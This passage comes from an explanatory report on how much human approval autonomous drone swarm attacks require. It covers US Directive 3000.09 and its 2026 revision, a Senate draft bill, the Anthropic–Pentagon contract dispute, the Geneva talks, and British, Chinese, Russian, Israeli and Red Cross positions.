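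Jamming makes the choice harder. Suppose it blocks half of the approval requests across the area. If the drones hold fire when they can't get approval, they hit about five launchers and one civilian vehicle. If they attack anyway, they hit about 11 launchers and six civilian vehicles. Holding fire spares five civilian vehicles but leaves more than five extra launchers in action, which may go on to kill people elsewhere. Commanders who accept these numbers could still disagree about which result is better.

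They could also disagree about the launcher crews. A rule against autonomous attacks on people might allow the forest mission because the software looks for vehicles, but the attack will probably kill the people in or near each launcher. Someone who judges the mission by civilian deaths may be satisfied with the limits on the forest mission, while someone who shares Heyns's and Asaro's view would want a person to consider each crew before the drones attack, even if that saved no civilians.

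## What governments and international bodies require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to drone swarms as it does to any weapon. Governments add their own policies, but few specify what a person must approve. The United States has published one of the most detailed policies. Under it, the army in the previous example could defend its airbase with a single authorisation. It could also send the drones after launchers anywhere in the search area with a single authorisation, if senior officials had first approved the weapon for that use.

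### "Human judgment" in US policy

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's internal policy for weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. The policy was first issued in 2012, and its main rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

US policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who studies the area, decides that the weapon suits the mission and releases it under the rules of engagement has exercised judgment, even if the drones then choose what to hit. A US government white paper from 2018 calls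 "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility lets one policy cover both missile defence and a hunt for launchers, but it does not guarantee the operator a minimum amount of time or information.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. In a note to Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says that the human judgment rule does not mean a human in the loop. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon, but few people use the phrase that way.

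### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role and not by how advanced the software is.

| Category | The operator's role | A swarm in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a "specific target group" | Drones divide up a tank column that the operator has chosen |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop the engagement | Drones intercept attackers near a base while the operator watches |
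| Autonomous, unsupervised | Activates the weapon | Drones search an area for any launcher and attack those they find |

The line between the first category and the other two depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. An operator who has chosen a column of ten tanks can therefore release a swarm with one approval. The weapon is still semi-autonomous if the software finds and tracks the tanks, decides the order of attack and guides each drone to its target. The definition does not require the operator to look at all ten tanks. If the operator instead ordered the same swarm to attack every tank of that model in a valley, it would be an autonomous weapon.

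### Who reviews the weapon

In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second.

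The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Testing has to include an enemy who adapts and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is particularly important for decentralised swarms. The officials review a type of weapon and its intended use, not a particular attack, so the commander still has to judge each mission.

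The directive sets no maximum error rate. It lists decoys and jamming among the causes of failure, and its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not specify whether hitting ten civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example, would be acceptable.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
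- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging equipment used in urgent or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles by engaging equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The airbase defence fits the second exemption as long as someone can stop the drones. Lockheed Martin's barrier of defending drones probably would too. The third exemption is looser in that its wording does not limit it to urgent or massed attacks. A commander could arguably use it to let a swarm strike a radar that threatened the swarm's drones, even a crewed one.

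The first exemption does not cover a swarm that requests approval while its radio works but is designed to choose targets by itself when the enemy jams it. That swarm has an autonomous mode, so it needs the review unless another exemption applies. The review must also be repeated if a change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures takes the weapon outside its earlier approval. Developers who update a swarm's software every few weeks would have to decide each time whether the update requires another review.

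The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon must now report any such waiver to Congress, and must also report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has also extended the annual report to cover legal reviews. These reports could eventually show how often officials refuse a weapon. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

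### When the tanks scatter

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published after the White House ordered a new revision in 2026, describes a case the definitions do not settle. A brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

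The difficulty grows quickly with time. At 20 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. Drones searching that circle must pick out tanks by their appearance, as if the operator had ordered an attack on a type of vehicle. The operator chose a group, but the drones can no longer tell which tanks were in it. A clearer rule might let the original approval stand only while a drone keeps the tanks in view. If it lost them, the swarm would need new approval or be treated as an autonomous weapon.

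Just Security also points out that the same drone can fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage. An outsider could not tell from the drone's hardware which arrangement a unit was using.

Other countries' definitions have the same weakness. The chair of the UN's expert group also describes these weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by their operator. Sari (2026) observes that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. If a person names a tank column and the software picks which tank in it to attack, either could be said to have selected the target.

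Another argument is that the definitions cover too little of the process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The directive now excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets may escape review. This seems to matter in cases like the disputed strike on the school in Minab, where people may have approved a target from an outdated record long before any weapon was in the air.

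### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest published version.

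The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It does not specify what the new directive should require before a strike. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hurried update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive and co-wrote the experiments on identifying aircraft, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

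### The Senate committee's provisions

A directive is easier to change than a law because the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

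The draft is more specific than the directive about what a weapon must let its operators do. They would have to be able to supervise it, intervene, stop it and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would ban using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

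Some of these requirements would be hard to apply to a swarm. One person cannot take manual control of 100 drones at once, and nobody can take control of a drone whose radio the enemy has jammed. The Pentagon might satisfy the manual control requirement with a single command that recalls the whole swarm, or by programming the drones to break off if they lose contact. The targeting records could be more useful than manual control, because investigators could compare what the software detected with what the operator saw, but the drones would have to send the records back before they exploded.

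The committee did not propose requiring approval for each target, and it urged the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons. Testing may also be a weak point, because the draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

The autonomous-weapons provisions are not yet law and could still change or be dropped. NOTUS reported during the summer that the Senate bill had not reached the floor. Congress was still considering additions to the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

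### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and other robots across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In a one-page memo dated 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon needs legislation to create the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

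The published plans do not specify who would authorise a swarm to use force. The command's approved mission is about building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces. Directive 3000.09 forbids combatant commanders to use a weapon in an unreviewed autonomous role without specific approval, and this would bind the new commander unless that rule is revised. The command could still affect human control in practice, for example by deciding how operators train and how many drones each supervises.

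### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a stricter limit by contract than the directive does. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That could include use in autonomous weapons, since US policy allows them after review. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States.

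On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. NSPM-11 later made part of the government's position general policy by requiring that no company be able to disable a military AI system or prevent its use.

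The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). These cases concern the government's power over a supplier and do not decide how much human approval a strike needs.

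### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. About 30 countries had called for a complete ban by early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many more want a binding agreement, which could ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 such countries halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026.

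Governments at the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than start treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. JURIST (2026), in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, attributes the outcome to both Russian and American opposition.

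That wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. A later meeting could adopt it as a protocol, which would bind the countries that joined, but any member could block this. Campaigners called the agreement empty. It does commit governments to work on a text, but it places no new limit on swarms deployed now.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its members have shown much broader support for new rules. In December 2025, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among those voting against. The resolution encouraged further work towards an agreement, but such resolutions do not bind governments. The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless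 they joined.

### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it proposes limits on the area, duration and scale of use. It also proposes that they attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects, while supervised by people who can intervene in time.

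These limits are much tighter than the US directive, but they do not rule out a single authorisation for several targets. A swarm defending a ship against drones on the open sea could meet them. The search for launchers among 1,000 civilian vehicles would breach them, as would the forest mission in the earlier example, where only 20 civilian vehicles were present. In the forest, a commander would have to wait until those vehicles had left or approve the targets individually. A swarm that lost contact through jamming would also fail the supervision requirement.

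### Other national policies

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The British one is "context-appropriate human involvement". In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the UK Ministry of Defence says this may mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The second option would allow a bounded mission. The British government has also said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The two positions are compatible only if a weapon operating within preset limits does not count as fully autonomous, although it could count as autonomous under the American definition.

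China has supported a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed features such as the complete absence of human control throughout a mission, no way to stop the weapon, and an ability to learn and expand its own functions beyond what people expect. A 2022 paper separated such "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous if people can suspend them at any time. A swarm with a working recall command might therefore be acceptable, but it would no longer meet the 2022 test if jamming cut off that command.

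Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. In its papers for the talks, it accepts that people should keep control over these weapons but leaves each country to choose how. That position allows almost any arrangement in which a person decides to launch the weapon. It would offer little basis for objecting to the drone that Ukrainian experts say chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, although the general duty to spare civilians would still apply.

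Israel also opposes a new treaty. Its representatives in Geneva have argued that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life, including when they design, test, approve and decide to use it. On that view, human approval of each target is one way to exercise judgment but isn't required. In response to the reports about Lavender, the Israeli military described a stricter procedure for targets that analysts choose before an attack, saying that analysts must examine these targets independently.

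Ukraine has endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which had 58 supporting countries by November 2024. The non-binding declaration calls for senior oversight, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but not for approval of each target. In the Ukrainian units that used Swarmer's software, soldiers chose the targets, which is more than the declaration calls for. The tests in Crimea, in which software chooses the targets, could also comply with it.

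### One authorisation for a whole attack

The table shows how these positions apply to an operator who wants to approve a swarm's attack once, without seeing each target. In the first case, the operator has chosen a particular group, such as a tank column. In the second, the operator gives the swarm an area and a type of target. Several answers are interpretations, because the texts do not address swarms directly.

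| Rule or position | Status | A chosen group | A type of target in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Yes | Yes, after senior review, or under an exemption or waiver |
| Senate committee draft | Not yet law | Yes | Yes, with supervision and a way to stop the attack |
| United Kingdom | National policy | Yes | Probably, if preset limits give enough control |
| China | Position in UN talks | Probably | Probably, if people can suspend the attack at any time |
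| Russia | Position in UN talks | Yes | Yes, in a form each country chooses |
| Israel | Position in UN talks | Yes | Probably |
| Declaration endorsed by Ukraine | Non-binding | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Red Cross | Proposal | Yes, within strict limits | Only military objects, with no civilians present and with supervision |

An attack can be unlawful even where the table has a "yes". A commander who used one authorisation to release a swarm into a crowded town could comply with the weapon's approval and still break the rules on distinction, proportionality or precaution. Those rules require the commander to consider what the drones are likely to hit, which means knowing how often the software is wrong in that kind of place. Without published error rates, outsiders can rarely check whether a commander had good reason to expect the attack to be lawful.
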